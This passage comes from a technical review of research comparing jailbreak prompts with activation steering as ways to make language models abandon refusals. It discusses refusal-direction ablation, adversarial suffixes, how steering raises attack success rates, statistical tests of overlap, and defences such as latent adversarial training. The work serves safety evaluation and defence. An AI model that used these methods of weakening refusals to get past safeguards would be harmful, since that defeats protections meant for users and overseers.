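But the distance they measured covers every dimension of the activations, and thousands of extra tokens may change many things unrelated to refusal. A long prompt could reduce the refusal component as much as steering does and still leave the activations further away overall. To rule out a shared mechanism, the researchers would have to compare the two methods along the refusal direction. The measure of success is also doubtful. In one sample with 64 examples, the model was asked for a program to break into a secure network and instead described a program to promote one.

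In another test, they showed the small Llama model a steered answer and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still did not match those of the steered model. The same text can therefore come from different internal states, so a difference in internal state is not evidence of a difference in behaviour.

### Signs of a shared route

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* contains some of the best evidence that prompts and steering can affect the same internal mechanism. Besides ablating the refusal direction, the researchers examined an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. In a small Qwen chat model, the suffix greatly reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The attention heads that contributed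 most to this component shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

The suffix therefore did something similar to ablation, but through text. It interferes with the computation that produces the refusal component, whereas ablation removes the component afterwards. This evidence covers only one type of attack on one small model. An optimised suffix has little in common with a persona description, so a persona prompt may weaken refusals differently.

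Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) offer a more general account in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, both methods change how strongly a model believes that some concept applies, for example that it should be playing a harmful character. Steering changes the prior, which is the strength of the belief before the model sees any examples. Examples in the prompt then supply evidence. In a simplified form, if p is the probability the model gives to the concept,

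$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \alpha k + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,$$

where b is the model's default, α is the steering coefficient, k is the effect of one unit of steering, and e_i is the evidence from example i.

In a hypothetical model with b = −4, the concept has a probability of about 2%. If steering adds 2, the probability rises to about 12%, and a few examples that add 2 have the same effect. With both, the sum is 0 and the probability is 50%. Two interventions that each have a small effect alone can therefore have a large effect when combined, even though each still adds the same amount.

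Mishra and colleagues argue that steering and in-context learning can't be equivalent because no set of examples reproduces a steered activation. They are right if equivalence means identical internal states. But the belief account is about how the two methods affect the model's behaviour, and many different activations could correspond to the same degree of belief, so neither the theorem nor the growing distance in the second search contradicts that account.

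Refusal also involves more than one step. Li and colleagues cite *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) for evidence that a model's recognition of harm can be separated from its refusal. An attack could make a request seem harmless to the model, or it could stop the model from refusing a request it still recognises as harmful. A prompt and a vector could both reduce the final refusal component while acting on different steps.

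Different prompts may also act through different mechanisms. Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, looked for the features behind harmful replies in Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders to find features active on harm-related words in 265 prompts from 14 categories of harm. They then amplified small groups of these features and had a language model score the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Amplification raised the scores most often in layers 14 to 25, across many of the categories.

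The same features had much less effect when the researchers replaced each prompt with a harmless rewrite. Das and colleagues take this to mean that the features are largely specific to the prompt, and they argue that a single refusal direction is not a full explanation. The evidence is limited because a model has less opportunity to write something harmful when the request is harmless, and because the researchers did not compare different types of jailbreak with each other. But if they are right, prompting has no single mechanism for steering to share, and a given vector might act through the same mechanism as some prompts but not others.

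### Steering combined with prompt attacks

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) also combine the two methods in *Steering Externalities*. They consider a developer who steers a model for a harmless purpose and an attacker who can only send it text. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B with two kinds of steering vector. One, built from 100 harmless instructions paired with refusing and compliant openings, made the models more compliant. The other encouraged answers in JSON, a format for structured data.

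Both vectors had their intended effects. On Gemma, for example, compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. But both also increased compliance with harmful requests. On 400 direct harmful requests, compliance steering raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised Llama-2's from 0% to 11.5%.

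The researchers then ran three automated attacks on Llama-2, each of which rewrites a request in response to the model's replies. They used 400 requests for Composition-of-Principles (CoP), which combines several persuasive strategies, and 50 each for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP).

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | No steering | JSON steering | Compliance steering |
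|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 77% | 88.75% | 95% |
| PAIR | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| TAP | 20% | 26% | 34% |

The CoP results with JSON steering suggest that the two methods reinforce each other. If the attack and the vector had independent chances of success on each request, their combined ASR would be 1 − (0.23 × 0.885), or about 80%, below the observed 88.75%. One explanation is that both weaken the same refusal mechanism, and steering brings some requests close enough to compliance for a prompt to succeed. However, they could also reduce refusals by acting at different points in the computation. The attack program also had the chance to adapt its prompts to the steered model.

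Under the belief account, the same vector should add the same amount to the log-odds of success whatever the prompt. In these figures, compliance steering raised the log-odds by 0.81 with PAIR, 0.72 with TAP and 1.74 with CoP. These shifts aren't equal, but the account applies to individual requests, and the log-odds of success rates averaged over requests of varying difficulty need not shift equally. The PAIR figure is also very uncertain, since it reflects a rise from 5 successes to 10.

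Xiong and colleagues propose that steering works mainly by changing how the reply begins. They compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models on the same text, which included 125 harmful answers from another model. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of the answer and less after that. A safety-trained model usually starts to refuse or help in those first tokens, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from them.

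If steering works by changing the probabilities of a response's opening words, that would explain why making a model start with a helpful word is about as effective. Prompts and steering vectors could act through different internal mechanisms and still both affect the choice of opening words. Xiong and colleagues measured these probabilities under steering but not under prompt attacks, so their result doesn't show whether prompts have the same effect.

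They also found that steering made harmful requests look more like harmless ones internally. They plotted the layer 30 activations in two dimensions using t-SNE and added a line separating harmful from harmless requests. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful requests across the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. t-SNE can distort distances, so the exact percentages mean little. Crossing the line is also a poor predictor of failure, since JSON steering moved almost as many requests but raised the attack success rate by less.

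### Removing the refusal component

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests how much of steering's effect depends on the refusal direction. The researchers steered six models from the Llama-2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using CAA vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, either directly or within one of two templates. One template forbids the usual refusal language, and the other makes the model start its response with a set sentence.

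Steering usually changed the ASR by less than 15 percentage points for direct requests, but some vectors raised it by more than 30 points when the researchers also used a template. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the ASR, as the meaning of those traits might suggest, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems unexpectedly lowered it.

Alignment with the refusal direction predicted these effects very well. For each vector, the researchers computed how much the ASR changed per unit of steering coefficient,

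$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3},$$

and compared it with the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. With the template that sets the opening sentence, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 on every model except the smallest. The same alignment also affected ordinary use. On the Qwen models, a self-awareness vector that points away from refusal made refusals of harmless requests rarer, and a vector that points towards refusal made them more common.

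The researchers then removed the refusal component from each vector before adding the vector to the activations. Directional ablation does the same subtraction, but on the activations themselves. If the vectors changed the ASR only through this component, their effect should have almost disappeared.

| Model | Correlation of refusal cosine with ASR slope | Average change in ASR, full vector | Average change in ASR, refusal component removed |
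|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.93 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.92 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.95 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.94 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

(All figures are for the template that sets the opening sentence.)

The effect fell by 15% to 25% on the models larger than 3 billion parameters and by 11% on the smallest, averaged over direct requests and both templates, so about three quarters or more of it remained. These are averages of absolute changes, which combine vectors that raise the ASR with vectors that lower it, so they don't show how much of the rise alone remained.

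A high correlation and a small causal effect are compatible. The refusal cosine may be a good predictor because vectors that point away from this direction also tend to point away from other directions involved in refusing. The researchers suggest something similar, citing *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* for evidence that refusal has several independent directions. They also point out that later layers may restore the missing component. A vector with no refusal component at the layer where it is added could still reduce refusal at later layers.

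The remaining effect may include ways of weakening refusal that prompts also use, so it isn't clear evidence for or against a shared mechanism. A more direct test would take requests that the model refuses by default but answers with either a persona prompt or a steering vector, then restore the refusal component to its default value at every layer under each method. If the model refused again in both cases, both methods would depend on that component. If refusals returned only under the prompt, the vector would have another way of preventing them. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

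## Testing whether two methods expose separate weaknesses

An evaluator doesn't need to know how prompting or steering works inside the model to test whether the two methods expose separate weaknesses. But "separate weaknesses" can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own test.

Saying that two methods expose separate weaknesses can mean three things. The first is that the methods make the model fail on different requests. To check this, the evaluator runs the same requests under both methods and counts how often both succeed. The second is that the persona or model that fails most often under prompting is not the one that fails most often under steering. The evaluator checks this by comparing rankings. The third is that a defence against one method leaves the other working. To test this, the evaluator has to train a model to resist one method and then attack it with the other.

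Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, prompting and steering can rank two personas differently without exposing separate weaknesses. Suppose a model fails on 10 requests when prompted with persona A and 40 when prompted with persona B, but on 80 when steered with A and 30 when steered with B. The ranking reverses, but if these failures are the first 10, 40, 80 and 30 requests on the same list, steering with A finds every failure that the other three conditions find.

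### Overlap between requests

Take an invented test in which an evaluator runs 200 harmful requests with a persona prompt and again with a steering vector.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt succeeds | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Prompt fails | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Each method has an attack success rate of 40% on the 200 requests. If the methods succeeded independently, we would expect both to succeed on 0.4 × 0.4 × 200 = 32 requests. Both succeeded on 50, so their successes overlap more than we would expect by chance.

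Cohen's kappa puts this on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The methods agree on the 50 requests where both succeed and the 90 where both fail, a share of 0.70. Chance alone would give 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. So

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.375,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

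The odds ratio is another measure of the same association. The odds that steering succeeds are 50 to 30 on requests where the prompt succeeds and 30 to 90 on requests where it fails, which gives an odds ratio of (50 × 90)/(30 × 30) = 5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7 to 9.2. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, so these results would be strong evidence against independence. However, the association could arise solely because some requests easily elicit failures under any method.

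Running both methods can be worthwhile even when their failures overlap far more than chance predicts. Together, the two methods found failures on 110 requests. The prompt alone found 80, so a prompt-only test would have missed 30 of the 110, or 27%.

### Why McNemar's test doesn't measure overlap

McNemar's test is a common choice for paired yes-or-no results, so it is tempting to use it here. It looks only at the requests on which the methods disagree. If b is the number on which only the prompt succeeds and c the number on which only steering does, the statistic is

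$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

In the example, b and c are both 30, so the statistic is 0 and the test correctly finds no difference between the two success rates. The test does not measure overlap, because it ignores the 50 joint successes and the 90 joint failures. The table below shows four possible outcomes of the same experiment, all with an ASR of 40% for each method.

| Both succeed | Prompt only | Steering only | Neither | Found by at least one | κ | Odds ratio | McNemar's χ² |
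|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | 5 | 115 | 85 | 0.90 | 345 | 0 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 110 | 0.375 | 5 | 0 |
| 32 | 48 | 48 | 72 | 128 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 150 | −0.46 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the top row, the methods find almost the same failures, and in the bottom row, they find mostly different ones. McNemar's test can't distinguish the two cases.

The test can also mislead by giving a significant result when one method found nothing that the other missed. If the prompt succeeded on 40 requests and steering succeeded on those 40 and 40 more, b would be 0 and c would be 40. The statistic would then be 40, which is highly significant.

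### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) brought this use of kappa into machine learning in *Beyond Accuracy*, calling it *error consistency*. They used it to test whether image-recognition networks see as people do. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most images however different their errors are, so raw agreement is a poor measure of their similarity. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured how far the actual agreement exceeded the agreement expected from the two accuracies alone. Different networks made strikingly similar errors, while the agreement between networks and people was little above chance. The same calculation works for elicitation methods, with "made the model fail" in place of "classified the image correctly".

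Language models can often be wrong in more than one way, so comparing their mistakes requires a more detailed measure than error consistency. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, which changes error consistency in two ways. It counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, and it uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options instead of only its top choice. With this measure, they found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

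A judge's verdict of "unsafe" does not distinguish plain compliance from compliance with a disclaimer, which Li and colleagues recorded separately. An evaluator comparing prompting and steering could sort unsafe responses by type and count the two methods as agreeing on a failure only if the types match. The evaluator could also sample several responses per request with each method and compare their success rates on that request, which would reduce the effect of luck compared with recording a single success or failure.

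Even then, the kappa between prompting and steering has to be compared with the kappa between two versions of the same method. Two wordings of the same persona prompt, for example, won't elicit failures on exactly the same requests. If their kappa is 0.4, a kappa of 0.375 between prompting and steering is no sign of separate weaknesses, but if it is 0.9, the lower agreement between the methods needs an explanation. Two steering vectors built from different halves of the training pairs provide the same kind of baseline for steering.

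### What the published rates already settle

Li and colleagues don't report which requests failed, so readers can't build a paired table from their study. Even with that data, their best-known result would be a poor test of whether the two methods expose separate weaknesses. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Conscientious Cooperator failed on about 14 of the 380 requests when prompted and about 311 when steered. If all 14 also failed under steering, the overlap would be as large as possible, yet kappa would be only about 0.02 because the methods would still disagree on nearly 300 requests. That overlap also wouldn't be very surprising, since 14 requests picked at random would all fall among the 311 about 6% of the time.

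The failure rates for each domain set a minimum for how many failures the two methods share. If two methods elicit failures on shares p and q of the same requests, both must do so on a share of at least p + q − 1. In the violence domain, the steered Cooperator failed on all 50 requests, including the two or so that the prompted version failed on. In code and cybersecurity, it failed on 49 of 50 and the prompted version on 7, so they share at least 6. Steering therefore found at least 8 of the roughly 14 prompted failures, and the prompt found at most six or seven that steering missed. For this persona, steering finds most or all of what the prompt finds and nearly 300 more, so the methods don't expose two different sets of failures.

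Low conscientiousness is more promising. Its prompted and steered ASRs are only about 12 points apart, close enough for kappa to be informative. The domain rates barely limit the number of shared failures, which could be anywhere from 7 to about 108. If the two methods cause failures on different requests, this is one of the personas where a paired table would show it.

### Whether the same personas are dangerous

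The published evidence for a reversal of rankings consists mainly of two correlations that Li and colleagues report between the prompted and steered ASRs of the 24 personas on Llama. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the ASRs follow a straight line, is −0.49 (p = 0.015). Spearman's, which uses only the order of the personas, is −0.37 (p = 0.074). Only Pearson's is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

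The Spearman figure can be reproduced from Li and colleagues' table of persona ASRs, but the Pearson figure of −0.49 can't. The table gives a Pearson correlation of about −0.33 (p ≈ 0.12). The −0.49 may come from an earlier version of the data. The caption to their scatter plot lists the "Anxious Impulsive" persona among those with a low steered ASR, but the table gives it 73.8%, one of the higher values. They also mention removing repeated entries from the steering results before compiling the table.

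Low conscientiousness and high neuroticism account for most of the remaining negative correlation. Both personas have high prompted ASRs and by far the lowest steered ones. Without them, Pearson's correlation is about 0.03 and Spearman's is about −0.21. The other 22 personas show little sign of a reversed ranking, so it would be more accurate to say that the prompted ranking doesn't predict the steered one.

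That is still notable, because the rankings from two kinds of prompt agree much more closely. On Llama, the system-prompt and few-shot rankings correlate at 0.85, although the persona description they share must account for part of that agreement.

#### The five-persona check

Li and colleagues also tested whether the reversal depends on the steering coefficient, using five personas and five coefficients. At the two lowest coefficients, 0.25 and 0.50, Spearman's correlation was −0.90 (reported p = 0.037). They describe the reversal as strongest when steering is weakest, and argue from this that it isn't an effect of steering strength.

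The p-value relies on an approximation that works badly with so few cases. Five personas can be ordered in only 120 ways, so the exact p-value can be found by counting. One order gives a correlation of −1, four give −0.90, and another five give equally strong positive correlations, so the exact two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. With five personas, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal could reach significance.

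The correlation is also unstable. At a coefficient of 1.0 the reported value is −0.80, but the ASRs in the main table give −0.90 for the same five personas. The difference depends on whether the Cooperator or high openness ranks first, and their ASRs in the main table are less than a point apart. A small change in one ASR can therefore shift the correlation as much as changing the coefficient from 0.50 to 1.0.

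The choice of personas also matters. The five include the two personas that drive the correlation among the 24 and the two with the highest steered ASRs, so it is not surprising that they show a much stronger reversal than the full set.

#### Twenty-four personas from five vectors

All these p-values are calculated as if the personas were independent. The steered personas aren't, because the researchers built all 24 by adding and subtracting the same five trait vectors. If the conscientiousness vector also encoded something unrelated to conscientiousness, perhaps because of the sentences used to build it, the effect would appear in every persona high or low in that trait. The prompted personas have a similar problem because they share adjectives.

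Adding more combinations of the same five vectors would not solve this. A stronger test would use many more traits, each with a vector built from its own sentence pairs. It would also rebuild some of the vectors from new sentences to measure how much the ranking changes by chance.

#### The other models

Li and colleagues report a prompted-steered correlation of 0.24 on Gemma-3-27B, which is not significant. The same calculation from their tables gives about 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.56 for Qwen3.5-27B. The two rankings are therefore negatively related on only one of the four standard models, and they agree moderately well on Qwen3.5-27B. However, the 0.56 correlation is based on small differences, since the steered personas on that model failed on only about 6 to 20 of the 380 requests.

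Another correlation in the paper seems to be wrong. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.699 between the steered rankings on Llama and Gemma, and conclude that steered rankings carry over between the two models. Recomputing it from the tables of persona ASRs gives about 0.23, which is not significant. The corresponding correlation for system prompts, 0.706, is reproducible. The lower value for steering better fits their overall argument, which is that prompted rankings carry over between models and steered ones don't. A low correlation is also expected when Gemma's steered ASRs are too close together to rank the personas reliably.

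### Whether one method predicts the other across models

Evaluators can rank models, as well as personas, by how vulnerable they are to each method. If the models most vulnerable to steering are also the most vulnerable to prompts, evaluators can use the results of one test to help predict the results of the other.

Che and colleagues have the largest set of results on this. They used eight unlearning methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions from each run and added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65. They then measured how much each of their five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering raised a model's score on multiple-choice questions about the subject. The training didn't use the prompt attacks, so they stood in for attacks that an evaluator hasn't foreseen.

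One of the six kinds of tampering resembles steering. It used an optimiser to search for a small change to the activations at layer 5 that would improve the model's answers to any question. Another kind used the same method on the vectors for the input tokens. The success of both was correlated with the success of the best prompt attack on each model. The same was true of pruning, which deletes the least important 15% of the weights, and of brief fine-tuning on harmless text.

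Results from fine-tuning on biology papers did not track those from the prompt attacks as closely, but fine-tuning usually did better. The better of two of these fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

Che and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the models' scores. Each model has 11 scores, one for each attack, and the analysis finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues conclude that the attacks exploit models "via related mechanisms".

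Other results in the same paper make this less clear. The prompt attacks correlated strongly with each other, at 0.78 to 0.97, while correlations involving tampering varied more and were mostly weaker. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that tampering and prompting work through different mechanisms. Both readings can be right if the main combination of scores reflects how thoroughly a model has unlearned the material. Early versions from a training run may be easy to attack by any method and late versions hard, so the scores would rise and fall together even if the attacks work differently.

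Tampering results helped predict how well the most successful prompt attack would do. When Che and colleagues made this prediction from four attacks, the fit improved from 0.77 with only prompt attacks to 0.83 when the four could include tampering. To make the test fair, they fitted the prediction on models from all but one unlearning method, leaving out each method in turn. Tampering did not improve predictions of how well the average prompt attack would do, for which other prompt attacks were the best guide.

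The study also tested a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen. The correlations were weaker, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still clearly predicted the attack's success. The activation attack, the closest method to steering in the study, predicted less well in this harder test. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. When the institute's own biology questions replaced the original ones, most of the tampering attacks were poor predictors of how the models would do.

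As with the personas, the 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent cases would, because they all come from one original model and most come from eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models aren't independent, and they don't use their p-values as formal tests.

#### The jailbreak experiments

Because recovering lost knowledge is a different task from getting past refusals, Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and the success of prompt attacks.

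They reasonably attribute this to having only nine models. With nine cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. The small sample also makes it less impressive that three components explained 96% of the variation this time, because nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways.

Some findings did carry over. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt attack on eight of the nine models, all except the one trained to comply. The success of tampering attacks also correlated with the success of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs.

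For refusals, nobody has shown that a model's vulnerability to steering predicts its vulnerability to ordinary prompt attacks. The persona results give some reason to doubt that it does, since Llama was the safest of the four standard models with system prompts and the least safe with steering.

### Whether a defence against one method stops the other

Correlations don't show whether two methods exploit the same weakness or merely succeed on the same fragile models. Training a defence against one method is closer to an experiment, because we can change one thing and observe what else changes. If a model trained to resist steering also resists prompts, the defence has probably repaired something that both methods relied on, but if prompts still work, they probably exploit a different weakness.

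A defence trained against one method may stop attacks from both only because it makes the model refuse more of everything, so the evaluator must also check harmless requests. A defence may also fail against the second method because it learned only the particular examples it was trained on, even if both methods expose the same weakness. To rule this out, the evaluator must test it on new attacks from the first method.

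#### Training against changes to activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave an early example of transfer from activations to prompts. For each harmful request x, an optimiser looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model more likely to write a harmful reply ỹ. The model then learns to write a refusal y despite that change. If f is the part of the model before the change and g the part after it, the training solves

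$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big), \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big),$$

where the loss 𝓛 is low when the model gives the specified reply a high probability, θ stands for the weights, and ε limits the size of the change. In practice, the researchers altered four layers at once, and only at the tokens of the request.

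They tested the trained models with prompts. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With perturbation training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Forced opening of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
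| Many examples plus greedy coordinate gradient | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient are automated searches that use gradients to choose tokens. Training on altered activations lowered the success rate of every attack whose rate was not already zero. Ordinary refusal training eliminated failures on direct requests but seems to have made the model more vulnerable to PAIR.

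The defended model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, so it had not simply learned to refuse. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The right-hand column combines two techniques, since the researchers altered the vectors for the input tokens as well as the later activations. They don't report either technique alone for Llama-3. In their Llama 2 experiments, altering the input vectors had already cut the success rate of greedy coordinate gradient from 16.8% to 1.9%, so the deeper layers may have contributed only part of the improvement. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the responses their automated judge labelled as successful attacks were false positives.

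They also used latent adversarial training on *backdoors*, hidden triggers trained into a model. The defender can't include the trigger in a prompt without knowing it, but Sheshadri and colleagues report that training against altered activations still helped to remove the unwanted behaviour.

#### Training on simulated jailbreaks

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence and a comparison with defences that learn from real prompt attacks. They started with AlphaSteer, an existing defence that steers a model back towards refusal when its activations look like those produced by a jailbreak. They trained it for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, adding one type of prompt attack at a time, and scored the responses with StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful a response is from 0 to 100.

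Training on greedy coordinate gradient lowered the score for that attack from 63.3 to 8.8, but the average for the five other kinds of prompt attack fell only from 59.0 to 32.3. Adding a second and a third attack to the training barely lowered the scores for the attacks still left out. The score for PAIR, for instance, fell from 38.5 to 37.5 with the second attack and to 35.7 with the third.

A defence that fails to transfer is therefore hard to interpret. All six attacks use prompts, yet a defence against one still leaves the others working fairly well. If a defence against prompts failed to stop steering, that alone wouldn't show that steering exploits a different kind of weakness. The defence would have to lose clearly more of its effectiveness against steering than it loses against other prompt attacks.

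Chen and colleagues avoid training on prompt attacks. Their method first searches for steering vectors that, when added at an early layer, cause large and consistent changes at a later one. The search penalises vectors that are too similar, so it returns a varied set. It does not target jailbreaks, but in a set of 128 vectors for Llama-3-8B, an average of 62 turned a refusal into a harmful reply for each request.

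The training then alternates between two steps. In one, an optimiser adjusts the vectors to produce activations that are hard for the current defence to correct. In the other, a small network learns to push those activations back towards refusal while leaving the activations of harmless requests almost unchanged. The correction depends on the activation, so the defence can push different activations in different directions.

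The table compares this defence with others. Each cell gives the average StrongREJECT score over six prompt attacks, then the share of harmless but suspicious-looking questions that the model refused.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9, 7.4% | 59.7, 1.7% | 33.3, 4.6% |
| AlphaSteer, trained on prompt attacks | 5.4, 24.4% | 5.9, 25.6% | 4.5, 25.5% |
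| Latent adversarial training | 5.1, 38.4% | 6.7, 32.3% | 5.8, 28.3% |
| Simulated jailbreaks | 4.0, 16.6% | 5.3, 20.7% | 4.5, 23.3% |

On Mistral, a defence trained on none of the six kinds of attack did slightly better than AlphaSteer, which by this stage had been trained on all six. This is the best evidence so far that steering can exploit many of the same weaknesses as jailbreak prompts, since a model protected against one becomes much harder to attack with the other.

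Some of the improvement may come from the models becoming more cautious in general. On Mistral, the new defence raised refusals of harmless questions from 1.7% to 20.7%, and its training had included questions from the same benchmark. Caution can't explain all of the improvement, because latent adversarial training led to more of these refusals than the new defence on all three models, yet had slightly higher harmfulness scores.

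Chen and colleagues describe the scores as mostly below 5%, but only 10 of the 18 combinations of model and attack were that low. PAIR and Tree of Attacks stayed above 5% on all three models. On Mistral, the score rose from 7.1% to 12.6% when the attacker searched for prompts with the defence switched on, and to 15.5% when the attacker could also inspect the defence. Without any defence, it was 63.3%.

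Chen and colleagues also measured how much the simulated activations overlapped with those from real jailbreaks. As training went on, the simulated activations lay increasingly within the region that each real attack occupies, and the harmfulness scores fell. When they trained on vectors that only made the model begin its reply with a fixed compliant phrase, the overlap grew for fewer kinds of attack and the defence was weaker. They present the overlap as a plausible explanation, not proof of cause.

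#### Transfer in the other direction

All these defences were trained on altered activations and tested against prompts. The persona studies raise the opposite concern, that steering will still work on models trained against prompts, as most developers' models are. In Mishra and colleagues' test, for example, adversarial training protected a Llama model against a forced opening but not against steering.

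If that pattern holds more widely, the two methods would not expose fully separate weaknesses. A defence against steering would also protect against prompts, but not the reverse. We would expect this if steering can put the model into most of the dangerous states that prompts can, as well as others. In the Cooperator's results on Llama, steering similarly found at least half of the prompted failures and hundreds of others.

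Gemma and the larger Qwen model fit this pattern less well, because persona prompts caused far more failures in them than persona vectors did. Unless the vectors were too weak, prompts may exploit a weakness in these models that steering with personality traits does not affect.

A crossed experiment could settle this by training one copy of a model to resist persona prompts and another to resist persona vectors, then testing both copies with both methods. It would also need prompts and vectors left out of the training, to measure how well each defence works against new attacks of its own kind, and harmless requests, to check whether either copy had learned to refuse too much in general. If the copy trained against vectors failed much more often with persona prompts than with new vectors, that would be good evidence of a weakness that persona steering misses. Li and colleagues trained no defences,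 while Sheshadri and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested theirs only with prompts.

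## How differing difficulty and strength distort the comparison

In the invented test of 200 requests, each method succeeded on 80 and both succeeded on 50, which gave an odds ratio of 5. Two methods with nothing in common could produce these numbers if some requests are easier than others. If one method is much stronger than the other, they could also produce very different lists of failures even when they exploit the same weakness.

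### Difficulty can look like a shared weakness

Suppose 100 of the requests are easy and each method succeeds on 70% of them, while the other 100 are hard and each method succeeds on 10%. Within each half, the methods succeed independently of each other.

| | Both succeed | Prompt only | Steering only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy requests | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 hard requests | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 1 |
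| All 200 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 5 |

The bottom row is the table from the original example. If the prompt succeeds on a request, the request is probably easy, so steering will probably succeed too. For someone who already knows which requests are easy, the prompt's success adds no information about whether steering will succeed.

An evaluator can correct for this by stratifying, which means grouping requests of similar difficulty and measuring the association within each group. If group k has $n_k$ requests, with $a_k$ joint successes, $b_k$ and $c_k$ successes by one method only, and $d_k$ joint failures, the combined odds ratio is

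$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}.$$

In the example, both sums are 4.41 + 0.81, so the ratio is 1.

Real requests differ in difficulty far more than this. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B with random vectors. The model complied with 13% of requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1% of those about economic harm.

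The evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the results they are comparing. If they kept only the requests on which at least one method succeeded, no joint failures would remain, and the odds ratio would be 0 however similar the methods were. They could instead measure how often other attacks succeed on the request or how often other models refuse it. They could also use the unsteered model's probability of starting a compliant answer. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) does something similar, scoring steering on the examples where the unsteered model shows the weakest preference for the target behaviour.

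A rough measure of difficulty removes only part of the distortion. If the evaluator put 20 of the 100 easy requests in the hard group and 20 of the hard ones in the easy group, the two methods would still look related, with a combined odds ratio of about 3.4, even though the entire association comes from difficulty.

Stratifying by difficulty can also hide a weakness that both methods exploit. A request may be easy because the model barely recognises it as harmful, and correcting for difficulty would remove that effect from the comparison. The correction suits the narrower question of whether the methods have anything in common beyond succeeding on requests that are easy for any attack. An evaluator who only wants to know how many failures a second test would add should use the uncorrected table.

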